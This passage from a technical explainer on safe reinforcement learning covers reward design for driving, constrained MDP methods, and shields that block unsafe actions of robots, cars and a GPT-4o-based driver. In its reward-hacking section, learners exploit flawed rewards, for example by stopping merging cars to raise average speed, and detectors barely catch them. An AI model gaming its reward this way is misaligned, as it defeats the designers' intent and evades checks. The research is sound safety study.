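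Constraints may be harder to apply to two-legged robots. According to *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), constraint settings that work on four-legged robots often make humanoids too cautious or prevent training from converging, because fewer policies satisfy all the limits. *LoComposition* (2026) describes an extension that can learn from stored experience, which other researchers tested on a humanoid model with simulated muscles.

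### A simple reward for driving

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 studies that used the CARLA simulator. More than 80 percent trained model-free learners, which can learn from a penalty only after they crash. Driving rewards often add up many terms, such as speed, lane position and direction, and each needs its own weight.

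Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) replaced this sum in *CaRL*, a driving planner that earns reward mainly for completing its route. Serious violations end the episode, while milder ones multiply the progress reward by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, a car that covers 2 percent of the route while breaking a rule earns 1 point instead of 2. Because progress earns positive reward, the car doesn't gain by ending the episode early, and a parked car earns nothing.

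The simple reward also made training easier to scale. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the amount of data per update, a standard learning algorithm failed with a popular summed reward but improved with their simple one. They trained on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded real traffic, using a single computer with eight graphics processors.

CaRL scored 64 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark of long routes, where the score combines route completion with deductions for violations. Earlier reinforcement learning methods with more complicated rewards scored well below that. On nuPlan, the same approach scored 91.3 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car it controlled. The simulator gives the planner the exact positions of other road users, so none of these scores reflect errors in recognizing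 them from camera images.

### When the reward leaves something out

Even with a well-chosen penalty, the learner may exploit a flaw elsewhere in the reward, scoring well on the reward as written while doing badly at what its designer wanted. This is called *reward hacking*. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied whether more capable learners do this more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on them, and scored the policies with a "true" reward that the learner never saw. The main experiment varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

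| Task | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell with size | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
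| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose control | Treatment cost left out | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars. Policies with small neural networks merged the cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Policies with networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the ramp instead. The more numerous cars on the highway then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations and the average travel time increased. This change was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

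The glucose result is less alarming than it looks in the table. The reward was based on Kovatchev's risk score, and larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues chose the patient's total expected cost as the true reward, with $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks used more than that per visit avoided. A patient who can't afford insulin could reasonably object, but the experiment is not evidence that stronger learners put patients at greater medical risk.

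Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Guessing would score 50 percent, and each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. Most of the flawed rewards also looked reasonable, because they correlated positively with the true reward even for the policies that exploited them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) explain in *Correlated Proxies* how such a reward can still fail. The correlation holds in the situations that an existing *reference policy* usually encounters, and the learner may move to others where it breaks down. They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the reference policy:

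true improvement ≥ (improvement on the flawed reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards, which must be positive, and both improvements are measured in standard deviations. χ² measures how differently the new policy and the reference policy distribute their time over situations and actions. It is 1 if the new policy spends all its time in half of the reference policy's usual situations, and 4 if it spends all its time in a fifth of them. Suppose r is 0.8 and the flawed reward improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

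This suggests subtracting a penalty for χ² from the reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and on a language model. In the glucose task, the true reward was now the patient's health and the flawed one was mainly treatment cost, the reverse of the earlier setup. Their penalty reduced reward hacking more effectively than the usual one, which compares only the probabilities of the two policies' actions. Small differences in action can add up to a large difference in the states a policy reaches. For example, a car that brakes slightly more at each step eventually stops on the ramp.

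The method needs a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, such as an existing insulin controller, and it discourages strategies far from that policy even when they are better. The engineer also has to weight the new penalty heavily enough to stop the learner from exploiting the flawed reward, but not so heavily that the learner hardly improves on the reference policy.

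## Keeping expected violations under a budget

To use a penalty, the engineer has to decide how many points to deduct for each violation. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the engineer instead states how many violations are acceptable, and the learning algorithm finds a penalty that keeps the learner within that budget.

### The constrained Markov decision process

In a CMDP, the learner receives two numbers at every time step, the reward r and a separate cost c. The cost is often 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, but it can also measure how far the system is beyond a limit. The task is to find the policy that maximizes

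E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

while keeping

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E means the average over many episodes, and d is the budget. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and budget.

Because the cost is discounted too, with γ = 0.99 a violation at step 300 uses only 5 percent as much of the budget as one at the start. For episodes of fixed length, engineers can avoid this by limiting the undiscounted total cost per episode, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) did in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

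Engineers can often take d from an existing requirement. For example, the clinical goal of spending less than 1 percent of the time below 54 mg/dL allows 2.88 five-minute readings a day below that level. With a penalty, the engineer would have to search for the value that gives the same result. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot accumulated a huge number of violations, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues write that limits on legged robots are easier to interpret and tune than weights because the limits are in physical units.

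A budget also lets a policy take a risk only some of the time. In the previous section's example, a shortcut gained 10 points at a 1 percent risk of a crash, and a fixed penalty made the car take it either always or never. If the budget is 0.2 crashes per 100 trips and the rest of the driving carries almost no risk, the best policy takes the shortcut on about one trip in five. This earns the most points the budget allows, though an engineer may be surprised that the car deliberately takes risks up to the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a CMDP may have to choose at random in this way.

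For a small system with known dynamics, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Robots and cars have far too many states for that, so their policies are neural networks trained in small steps.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The most common method adds a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which serves as an adjustable penalty per unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes.
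2. Calculate the average cost per episode, C.
3. Change the multiplier to λ + K(C − d), or to zero if the result is negative. K sets how fast it changes.
4. Update the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.

Suppose a walking robot is allowed to exceed a torque limit in 25 time steps per episode, λ starts at 0.5, and K is 0.02. The last column of the table is for a variant explained below.

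| Round | Average cost | Excess over budget | New λ | New λ with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

If each step above the torque limit earns an extra point by making the robot faster, the step gains a net 0.5 points at the initial λ, so training still favors exceeding the limit. At a λ of 1.2, each such step loses a net 0.2 points. Ideally, λ settles at the value where the average cost equals the budget, or at zero if the robot stays within budget without any penalty. In the shortcut example, that value is 1,000 points per crash.

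In practice, λ often overshoots. In round 3 of the example, the cost is already well under budget, yet λ is higher than it was after round 1. λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it comes down only after the cost has been under budget for some time. By then the policy has become too cautious. As λ falls, the cost climbs again, and λ is now too low to stop it. Convergence proofs for the method require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the learner may go through many policies that exceed the budget before it converges.

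Stooke and colleagues recognized this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that responds only to the accumulated error (the "integral" part of a PID controller, like those in some insulin pumps) tends to oscillate. They added the other two parts:

λ = K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (rise in cost since the last round)

The proportional term, K_P, makes the penalty strongest when the excess is largest. With K_P = 0.02 and the same three costs, λ peaks in round 1 and falls below the ordinary multiplier by round 3, as the last column shows. The derivative term, K_D, can act before the cost reaches the budget. If K_D is 0.05 and the average cost rises from 10 to 20, the term adds 0.5 to λ, even though the cost is still below the budget of 25.

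Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move among hazards. The ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot in most of the environments, and the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high. A much larger K_I also stopped the oscillation, but the penalty swung between extremes and the robots earned lower rewards. The method makes violations during training fewer and shorter but cannot rule them out, because λ changes only after the cost has risen.

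### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every intermediate policy within budget during training, as well as the final one. Before making an update, it estimates the expected violations under the new policy.

Such an estimate is reliable only for small changes, so CPO keeps each new policy within a *trust region* around the old one. It measures the difference between the two policies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both choose every action with the same probability and grows as their action probabilities differ more. The average divergence over the states the robot visits must not exceed a small number δ.

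Within this region, CPO treats the cost as a linear function of the change in the policy. Suppose the current cost is 20, the budget is 25, and the update that would raise the reward most would add 8 to the cost, for a predicted total of 28. CPO instead looks for the update with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most 25. It then checks the result against the recorded episodes and shortens the step if necessary. It also calculates a new multiplier for every update, so no excess from earlier updates carries over.

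Sometimes no update in the trust region can bring the cost within the budget. This happens, for example, when the cost is 40, the budget is 25, and one update can lower the cost by at most 6. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the cost as much as possible regardless of the effect on the reward.

In tests with a simulated point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO held the cost close to the limit. The ordinary multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On one task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

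CPO has a mathematical guarantee, but a weak one. If the old policy is within budget, the new one exceeds it by at most

√(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in long-run cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the excess could be as high as 140, but when each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty.

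The approximations in the practical version of CPO can also lead to violations during training, as Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*. Stooke and colleagues report that simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in a later comparison in Safety Gym.

### What an average can hide

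Suppose two glucose controllers are each allowed an average of one reading per day below 54 mg/dL, with readings taken every five minutes. The first causes one such reading every day. The second causes none for 99 days and then 100 in a row on the next day. Both meet the budget, but the second leaves the patient with dangerously low glucose for eight hours and 20 minutes, which may be fatal.

The second controller is also hard to detect in training. If each round simulates 20 days, 82 percent of rounds contain no bad day. In those rounds the measured average cost is zero, so the multiplier falls and the learner can take more risk. In a round with one bad day, the measured average cost is five times the budget.

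Other kinds of limit treat the two controllers differently. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines most of the ones in the table. The limit on the worst days applies to the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over the worst X% of outcomes for a chosen X.

| Limit | One low reading every day | 100 low readings on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| On average, at most 1 low reading per day | Meets it | Meets it |
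| Low readings on at most 1% of days | Breaks it | Meets it |
| At most 1 low reading on every single day | Meets it | Breaks it |
| On the worst 5% of days, at most 1 low reading on average | Meets it | Breaks it (average 20) |
| No low reading at any time step | Breaks it | Breaks it |

A limit on probability does not help here, because it treats a day with 100 low readings the same as a day with one. A limit on the expected cost at each time step does not help either. The second controller satisfies a limit of 0.01 at every step, because the reading at any given time of day is low on at most one day in 100.

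For low glucose, a cap on each day or on the worst days works better, along with an average budget to keep the total down. An average budget alone suits time spent with glucose above 180 mg/dL, where the harm mostly builds up over years, and wear on a robot's motors. Self-collision needs a limit at every time step, which is realistic because the engineer knows the robot's shape.

A limit on the probability per trip makes sense for car crashes. Other drivers make zero risk impossible, and a crash is no less serious if the contact lasts only one time step. Speed needs a limit that applies at every time step and changes along the road.

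The stricter limits are harder to train with. According to the survey, most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions instead of solving problems with a probability limit directly. One approximation is a more cautious limit on an average. Mestres and colleagues show that the chance of any violation in T steps stays below p if the expected discounted number of violating steps is below γᵀp, because each violation in that period counts for at least γᵀ. For p = 1 percent and γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.0037 when T is 100. When T is 1,000, it is about 0.0000004, which is too small to verify with any realistic number of training episodes.

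Limits on the worst cases also need a lot of data, since only one episode in 20 falls in the worst 5 percent. *TRC* (2023) combines such a limit with a trust region like CPO's.

The word "probability" can also be misleading. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a study of the two-legged robot Bolt, limits the probability of breaking each constraint. But it measures that probability over time steps rather than episodes, so the limit is still a budget on average violations.

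### Training for zero violations

Setting the budget to zero removes the problem with averages, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations practically never happen. But *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explains that the usual algorithms work badly with a zero budget. The ordinary multiplier can then only rise, because the cost can never be under budget. CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps and may learn to avoid the task instead of the danger.

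Suppose a delivery robot collides with people if it runs down a corridor but not if it walks. Early in training, the robot sometimes runs, so entering the corridor is risky. The robot may reduce collisions most quickly by avoiding the corridor. If it does, it never learns to walk through and make the delivery.

SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimization) requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction. Wagner and colleagues set this share to 75 percent. The rest of the permitted change can go toward reward. For example, if the best update for safety would lower the cost by 4, SB-TRPO requires a reduction of 3. If the best update for reward would raise the cost by 2, SB-TRPO mixes five parts of the safety update with one part of the reward update, which gives (5 × (−4) + 2)/6 = −3. With a required share of 100 percent, the method behaves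 like CPO.

Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero and compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The table shows results for SB-TRPO and two of the other methods on four of the tasks. The first number is the share of episodes without a violation, and the second is the average reward when an episode with a violation counts as zero.

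| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Ordinary multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car robot, driving in a circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 1.0 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car robot, reaching goals | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.7 | 45%, 1.2 |
| One-legged hopper, speed limit | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 |

On the two goal tasks, CPO was safer than SB-TRPO but earned a negative reward, so it was of no use for the task. SB-TRPO made progress but had a violation in about a third of the episodes, which is good for the benchmark but far from enforcing a hard limit. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards during deployment and assume that training takes place where violations do no harm.

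When Wagner and colleagues raised the budget from zero to 15 for the other methods, the policies on the easier tasks became clearly less safe and earned little more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety fell.

### Returning to the budget faster

Many researchers still use a positive budget, and a common value in these benchmarks is 25 per episode. In *CSPO* (2026), Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon address the slow response of the multiplier by adding a second penalty that applies only while the cost is over budget:

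total penalty = λ + α × excess/‖∇C‖²

Here ‖∇C‖ measures how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the policy, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3 and an excess of 10, the extra penalty is 0.75 if ‖∇C‖ is 2, but only 0.03 if ‖∇C‖ is 10. When the cost responds strongly, a small correction is enough, and a larger one would overshoot.

In tests on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25, CSPO earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within budget on each of the four navigation tasks. Its margins over the ordinary multiplier were modest. When a point robot had to reach goals, CSPO earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while the ordinary multiplier earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. CPO earned 22.6 but exceeded the budget, with a cost of 26.9. The PID version earned only 6.4 on this task but came close to CSPO on a walking task, so good settings for one task may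 not suit another. On a running task, a competing method earned 2,871 within the budget, while CSPO earned 2,008.

These rewards are not comparable with SB-TRPO's, because SB-TRPO was tested with a budget of zero on the hardest version of each navigation task. On the navigation tasks, CSPO's robots used nearly all of their budget, which is appropriate when violations are merely undesirable. Belouadah and colleagues warn that their estimate of ‖∇C‖ may become noisy when costs are sparse, as they are when violations are rare and severe.

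### Replacing reward terms on legged robots

Designers of walking robots often add many terms to the reward, for quantities such as joint speed, torque and body tilt, and then tune their weights together. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) turned many of these terms into constraints. They trained controllers for several legged robots of different shapes and sizes to cross difficult terrain, in simulation and in reality, and had to tune only one reward coefficient.

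The number of decisions doesn't fall as much as that suggests, because the engineer still has to choose a threshold for every constraint. But the engineer can look up a torque or speed limit in the motor's data sheet, and do so again when the motor changes, which isn't possible for a weight of 0.002 on squared torque.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that multiplier methods typically need a separate value function (a learned prediction of future cost) for each constraint, and that training becomes less stable as constraints are added. This is partly why some researchers prefer Constraints as Terminations, the method from the previous section that reduces future reward after a violation. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* describes constrained learning on real humanoids as an open challenge.

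Most of these robots learn in simulation, where violations are harmless. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports that no constrained method can yet guarantee close to zero violations when learning happens on the robot itself. It proposes continuously adjusting the reward weights according to how close the robot is to each limit.

### Learning the cost from human comparisons

All of these methods need a cost function, but some limits are hard to write down. A passenger can tell that a lane change felt dangerous without having a formula for it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), Li, Ruan and Geng learn the cost from people who compare two recorded runs, choose the safer one, and label each as safe or unsafe.

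The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If a neural network gives two runs total costs of C₁ and C₂, the model predicts that people prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

For costs of 1 and 3, this is 88 percent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the answers. The safety labels set the zero point, so safe runs have costs of zero or less and unsafe runs have positive costs.

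The answers show which runs are worse but give little information about how much worse, and a budget on the average cost depends on the size of that difference. Suppose 90 percent of runs have a cost of −1 and the other 10 percent are crashes. If the network gives each crash a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the policy appears to be within its budget of zero. If the correct value is 20, the average is 1.1 and the policy is over budget, even though both values rank the runs in the same order. Li and colleagues argue that this error is typical because one violation often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs.

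Their remedy is to train the network to give unsafe runs a cost above some positive number δ instead of above zero. In a navigation task with a true budget of 20, training with the ordinary comparison model led to a true cost of 27.0, compared with 18.5 for the corrected model and 20.7 for the real cost function. The rewards were similar, at 24.3, 23.4 and 23.5. In a task where the robot pushes an object, the corrected model also stayed within budget but got a reward of 3.2, a third less than the 4.8 with the real cost function. In two simulated highway tasks with a budget of 0.1, its costs were 0.07 and 0.08.

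The correction depends on choosing δ well. A value of 1 worked best, 0.1 was too small to help much, and 2 made the policy too cautious. Li and colleagues could choose among these values by comparing the results with the real cost function, which an engineer who needs this method does not have. The method also assumes that people's answers are correct and consistent, although two passengers may well disagree about the same lane change.

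A cost learned from people's judgments of recorded runs has no physical unit, so an engineer loses the main convenience of a budget, which is being able to set the limit at a value like 2 m or 54 mg/dL. The engineer also can't easily tell from the network which situations will be scored as unsafe. And because people can only judge the runs they see, the learned cost may miss a danger that never appears in the recordings.

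## Checking and blocking actions before they are taken

Penalties and budgets make violations rarer, but a trained policy can still choose a dangerous action. A shield can block that action before the robot, car or pump carries it out. To do this, it needs a rule about what must not happen and a model of what each action could lead to.

### Masking and overriding

A shield that acts before the policy chooses an action gives the policy a *mask*, a list of the actions it may pick from. Suppose a driving policy has a 60 percent chance of changing lane, a 30 percent chance of keeping its speed and a 10 percent chance of braking. If the mask rules out the lane change, the chance of keeping its speed rises to 75 percent and the chance of braking to 25 percent.

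A shield that works afterwards lets the policy choose any action, then overrides unsafe choices. In the same situation, it would replace the lane change 60 percent of the time with an action it selects, such as braking. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a mask, while overriding is easier to add to the rest. Overriding also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. As a compromise, the policy can rank its actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

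The simplest shields are hand-written rules. Nikonova and colleagues wrote rules for video games, such as not moving up when a car is directly above, and replaced each forbidden action with a random permitted one. Such rules are based only on the immediate surroundings, so they can let the learner reach a state where failure is unavoidable.

### From a rule to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield that looks as far ahead as necessary. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The rule, written in temporal logic, is that the tank must never run dry or overflow, and that the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The model gives only ranges for the flow, with an open valve letting in 1 to 2 liters per second and users drawing 0 to 1. The learner tries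 to save energy and has to discover how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The method turns the rule and the model into a game. Each second, one player opens or closes the valve, and an opponent picks any inflow and outflow within the model's ranges. A position in the game consists of the water level, the valve setting and the time since the valve last changed. The computer then works backward:

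1. Mark every position that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every position from which the opponent can force the game into a marked position, whatever the first player does.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.

The unmarked positions are the *winning region*. The shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to another position in this region.

Suppose the tank holds 1 liter and the valve must stay closed for one more second. The opponent can drain the last liter, so the computer marks this position. On the next pass it marks 2 liters with two seconds to wait, and then 3 liters with three seconds to wait. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve below 4 liters. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 liters, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 liters. The engineer doesn't have to calculate either limit by hand.

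The full game for the tank has 602 positions, and its shield took less than a second to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a simulated car that had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shield for the car took two seconds to compute. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

### What the shield guarantees

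A shield built this way keeps the system from ever breaking the rule, during training or afterwards, however bad the policy is. It always leaves at least one action available, and it blocks an action only if a violation could follow under the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove these properties on the assumption that the model covers everything the real system can do. The shield can be unsafe if the model omits some of that behavior, whereas including behavior that never occurs only makes it more cautious. The shield must also measure the water level correctly, and the system must start inside the winning region.

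If the real inflow can reach 3 liters per second, a valve that opens at 93 liters can add 9 liters in three seconds and overflow the tank. The construction also counts any behavior outside the model as a win for the first player, because the proof covers only systems that fit the model. As a result, the shield permits every action once a reading contradicts the model, so an engineer should add an alarm and a fallback for that case.

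A worst-case shield is useless where no action is safe against everything that could happen, as on a road with unpredictable drivers. Koenighofer and colleagues describe *probabilistic shields*, which permit an action if the system could still keep the chance of a violation within the next h steps to at most ε. However, this does not limit the total risk over those h steps to ε, because the shield checks each action separately. Suppose the limit is 10 percent over four steps, and a risky action has an 8 percent chance of causing a crash. The shield permits the action every time, because the policy could act safely afterward. A policy that takes it four times has a 1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 28 percent chance of crashing. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court and colleagues, 2025) offers a strict guarantee on the overall probability of a violation, in training and in use, but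 the engineer must know the probabilities that matter for safety.

### What overriding does to learning

When a shield overrides an action, the learner receives a reward for something its policy did not choose. Suppose a car's policy proposes to accelerate toward a slow truck, the shield brakes instead, and the car earns 0.6 points. The learner can treat this in several ways:

- **Credit braking alone.** This is accurate, and Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action. But the learner gets no information about accelerating, so the policy may keep proposing it.
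- **Credit accelerating as well.** The learner comes to value accelerating at 0.6 points, which is correct only as long as the shield turns it into braking.
- **Credit braking and penalize accelerating.** The learner can find out that the proposal was bad without the car ever carrying it out.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training under either of the last two options. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy will propose only safe actions, and without a penalty, unsafe proposals can be part of the best policy. The penalty can also hurt performance. In one test, a robot had to cross a grid without hitting a moving opponent, and only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path.

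Masking avoids the question of credit because the policy picks only permitted actions. But the learner never tries the forbidden ones, so its estimates for them are little more than guesses, and the policy may choose one if the mask fails in use. An engineer who wants the policy to be safe on its own can gradually switch off the shield in simulation, and should at least test the policy without it.

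Leaving safety to the shield can also speed up learning. In a simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to collide with it. Because the shield handled collision avoidance, the learner mastered the delivery with a fraction of the training it otherwise needed. They also warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning, because the learner explores too little to find the best policy.

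### Keeping a way out in traffic

Driving software can check each maneuver when the policy proposes it, because nobody can solve a game in advance for every road and every arrangement of cars. *Reachability analysis* computes every position that other road users could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds, given limits on their speed and acceleration. A maneuver is acceptable if the car can complete it without entering any of these positions and still has a fallback at the end, such as braking to a stop.

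Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s in the right lane, 28 m behind a truck that is doing 15 m/s. In the left lane, another car is 12 m behind and doing 25 m/s. All vehicles can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the truck brakes fully, it stops after 15²/16 ≈ 14 m, so the car has 28 + 14 = 42 m in which to stop. The policy ranks three actions, and the shield checks them in order:

1. **Move to the left lane at the same speed.** The lane change takes three seconds. The car behind gains 5 m every second, so it could arrive after 2.4 seconds. Its driver would probably slow down, but the shield can't rely on that and rejects the action.
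2. **Stay in the lane and keep the speed.** The car would travel 20 m before the next decision, in one second, and then need 25 m to stop. The total of 45 m is 3 m too long, so the shield rejects this too.
3. **Stay in the lane and slow down at 2 m/s².** The car would travel 19 m in the next second, reach 18 m/s and need about 20 m to stop. The total is 39 m, so the shield permits the action.

If the third action had also failed, the car would have braked fully at once and stopped within 25 m. This fallback exists because the shield approved the previous action only after checking that it would leave the car a fallback. As long as the car starts in a safe state, the same argument holds at every later step. The argument fails if another vehicle exceeds the assumed limits, for example if the truck hits something and stops instantly.

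*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) used reachability analysis to check the decisions of a language model instead of a reinforcement learner. The language model reads a description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of actions, which the software translates into temporal logic. In one test, the car approached an intersection in a German city at 7.7 m/s, and the user's instruction was "drive faster". The model, GPT-4o, first proposed accelerating and moving to the right lane. The analysis showed that after 2.4 seconds, every position the car could reach would overlap with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead, so the check rejected the action. It also rejected moving right at the same speed, but accepted slowing down in the same lane.

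When Lin and colleagues added three traffic rules to the check, the last action failed too. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking hard, and another rule forbids hard braking without a reason. The fallback then stopped the car.

In highway simulations, they also compared versions of the system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal verification. The ranges in the table cover three traffic settings, with 30 runs each.

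| What the system checked | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time steps using the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, no formal check | 53–93% | 95–117 m | none |
| Most likely movements of other cars | 73–83% | 94–114 m | 7% |
| All lawful movements | 100% | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| All lawful movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

The second and third rows differ mainly in how the software predicts other cars. Checking only their most likely movements still led to collisions in about a fifth of the runs, while checking all lawful movements prevented every collision and reduced the distance driven by at most 12 percent. The traffic rules reduced the distance further, partly because most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first. Each run lasted six seconds, so the 90 runs in each row amount to nine minutes of driving, far too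 little to estimate how often rare accidents would happen.

The check can't guarantee that a safe path exists, because the exact set of positions the car can reach is too hard to compute and the software uses a slightly larger set instead. If the larger set is empty, the maneuver is certainly unsafe. If it isn't empty, a safe path probably exists, but the planner still has to find it, and the fallback has to cover the cases where the planner can't.

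Checking took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a much smaller model took 0.67 seconds. The simulated car made a decision every 0.2 seconds, so both language models would be too slow to do this in a real car.

### A simpler mask for highway driving

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, replaced the full analysis with a lookup table. The software checks whether the car is a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, both in its own lane and in the next one. For each of the 16 possible combinations of results, the table lists which of four actions (speed up, keep the speed, slow down or change lane) the car may take. For example, if only the gap ahead in its own lane is too short, the car may slow down or change lane.

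When a mask blocks a network's highest-ranked action, most methods take the next-highest. Yan and colleagues instead trained 11 networks, each with a different set of available actions, and their method switches to one trained without the blocked action. They tested it in the CARLA driving simulator, including in traffic where neighboring cars sometimes cut in at close range. The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision.

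| Method | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting | Two lanes with cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 8.6% | 97.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 96.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 37.9% |
| Mask, next-best action | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 38.0% |
| Same, with improved lane logic | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 87.5% |
| Full method with 11 networks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

In ordinary traffic, all three masks nearly eliminated collisions. With cut-ins, most of the improvement over the basic mask came from the lane logic, which, among other changes, applies the distance rules of both lanes to a car that straddles the line. Describing the traffic accurately in the rule therefore mattered more than adding networks. With the networks, the car also reached the exit more often, in 80 percent of episodes, compared with 42 percent with the basic mask and 50 percent with the improved lane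 logic.

On a three-lane road, the full method had no collisions in 1,000 ordinary episodes, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3 percent. When other cars cut in, it collided in 13.4 percent of episodes. A car that cuts in closely enough can make a collision unavoidable before the mask can prevent it. The tests were also easier than real highway driving, because the learner's car never exceeded 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the simulator supplied the exact positions of all vehicles.

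### Checking a robot's footholds

A walking robot's controller sends commands to a dozen or more motors many times a second, so a shield has no short list of actions to check. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) checks the planned footholds instead. Its policy receives a target position for each foot and turns these targets into joint movements 50 times a second. Where the feet land largely determines where the rest of the body goes, and the policy can keep following the current plan while a computer works out the next one.

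The system simulates the next five footsteps with full physics, including the policy's responses. If it predicts no collision, it keeps the plan. Otherwise, it generates 512 variations of the plan and shifts any foothold that lies inside an obstacle. It simulates every variation, scores each for safety and progress, and averages them into a new plan, giving the best ones the most weight. The system normally repeats this three times and sends the first of the new footholds to the policy.

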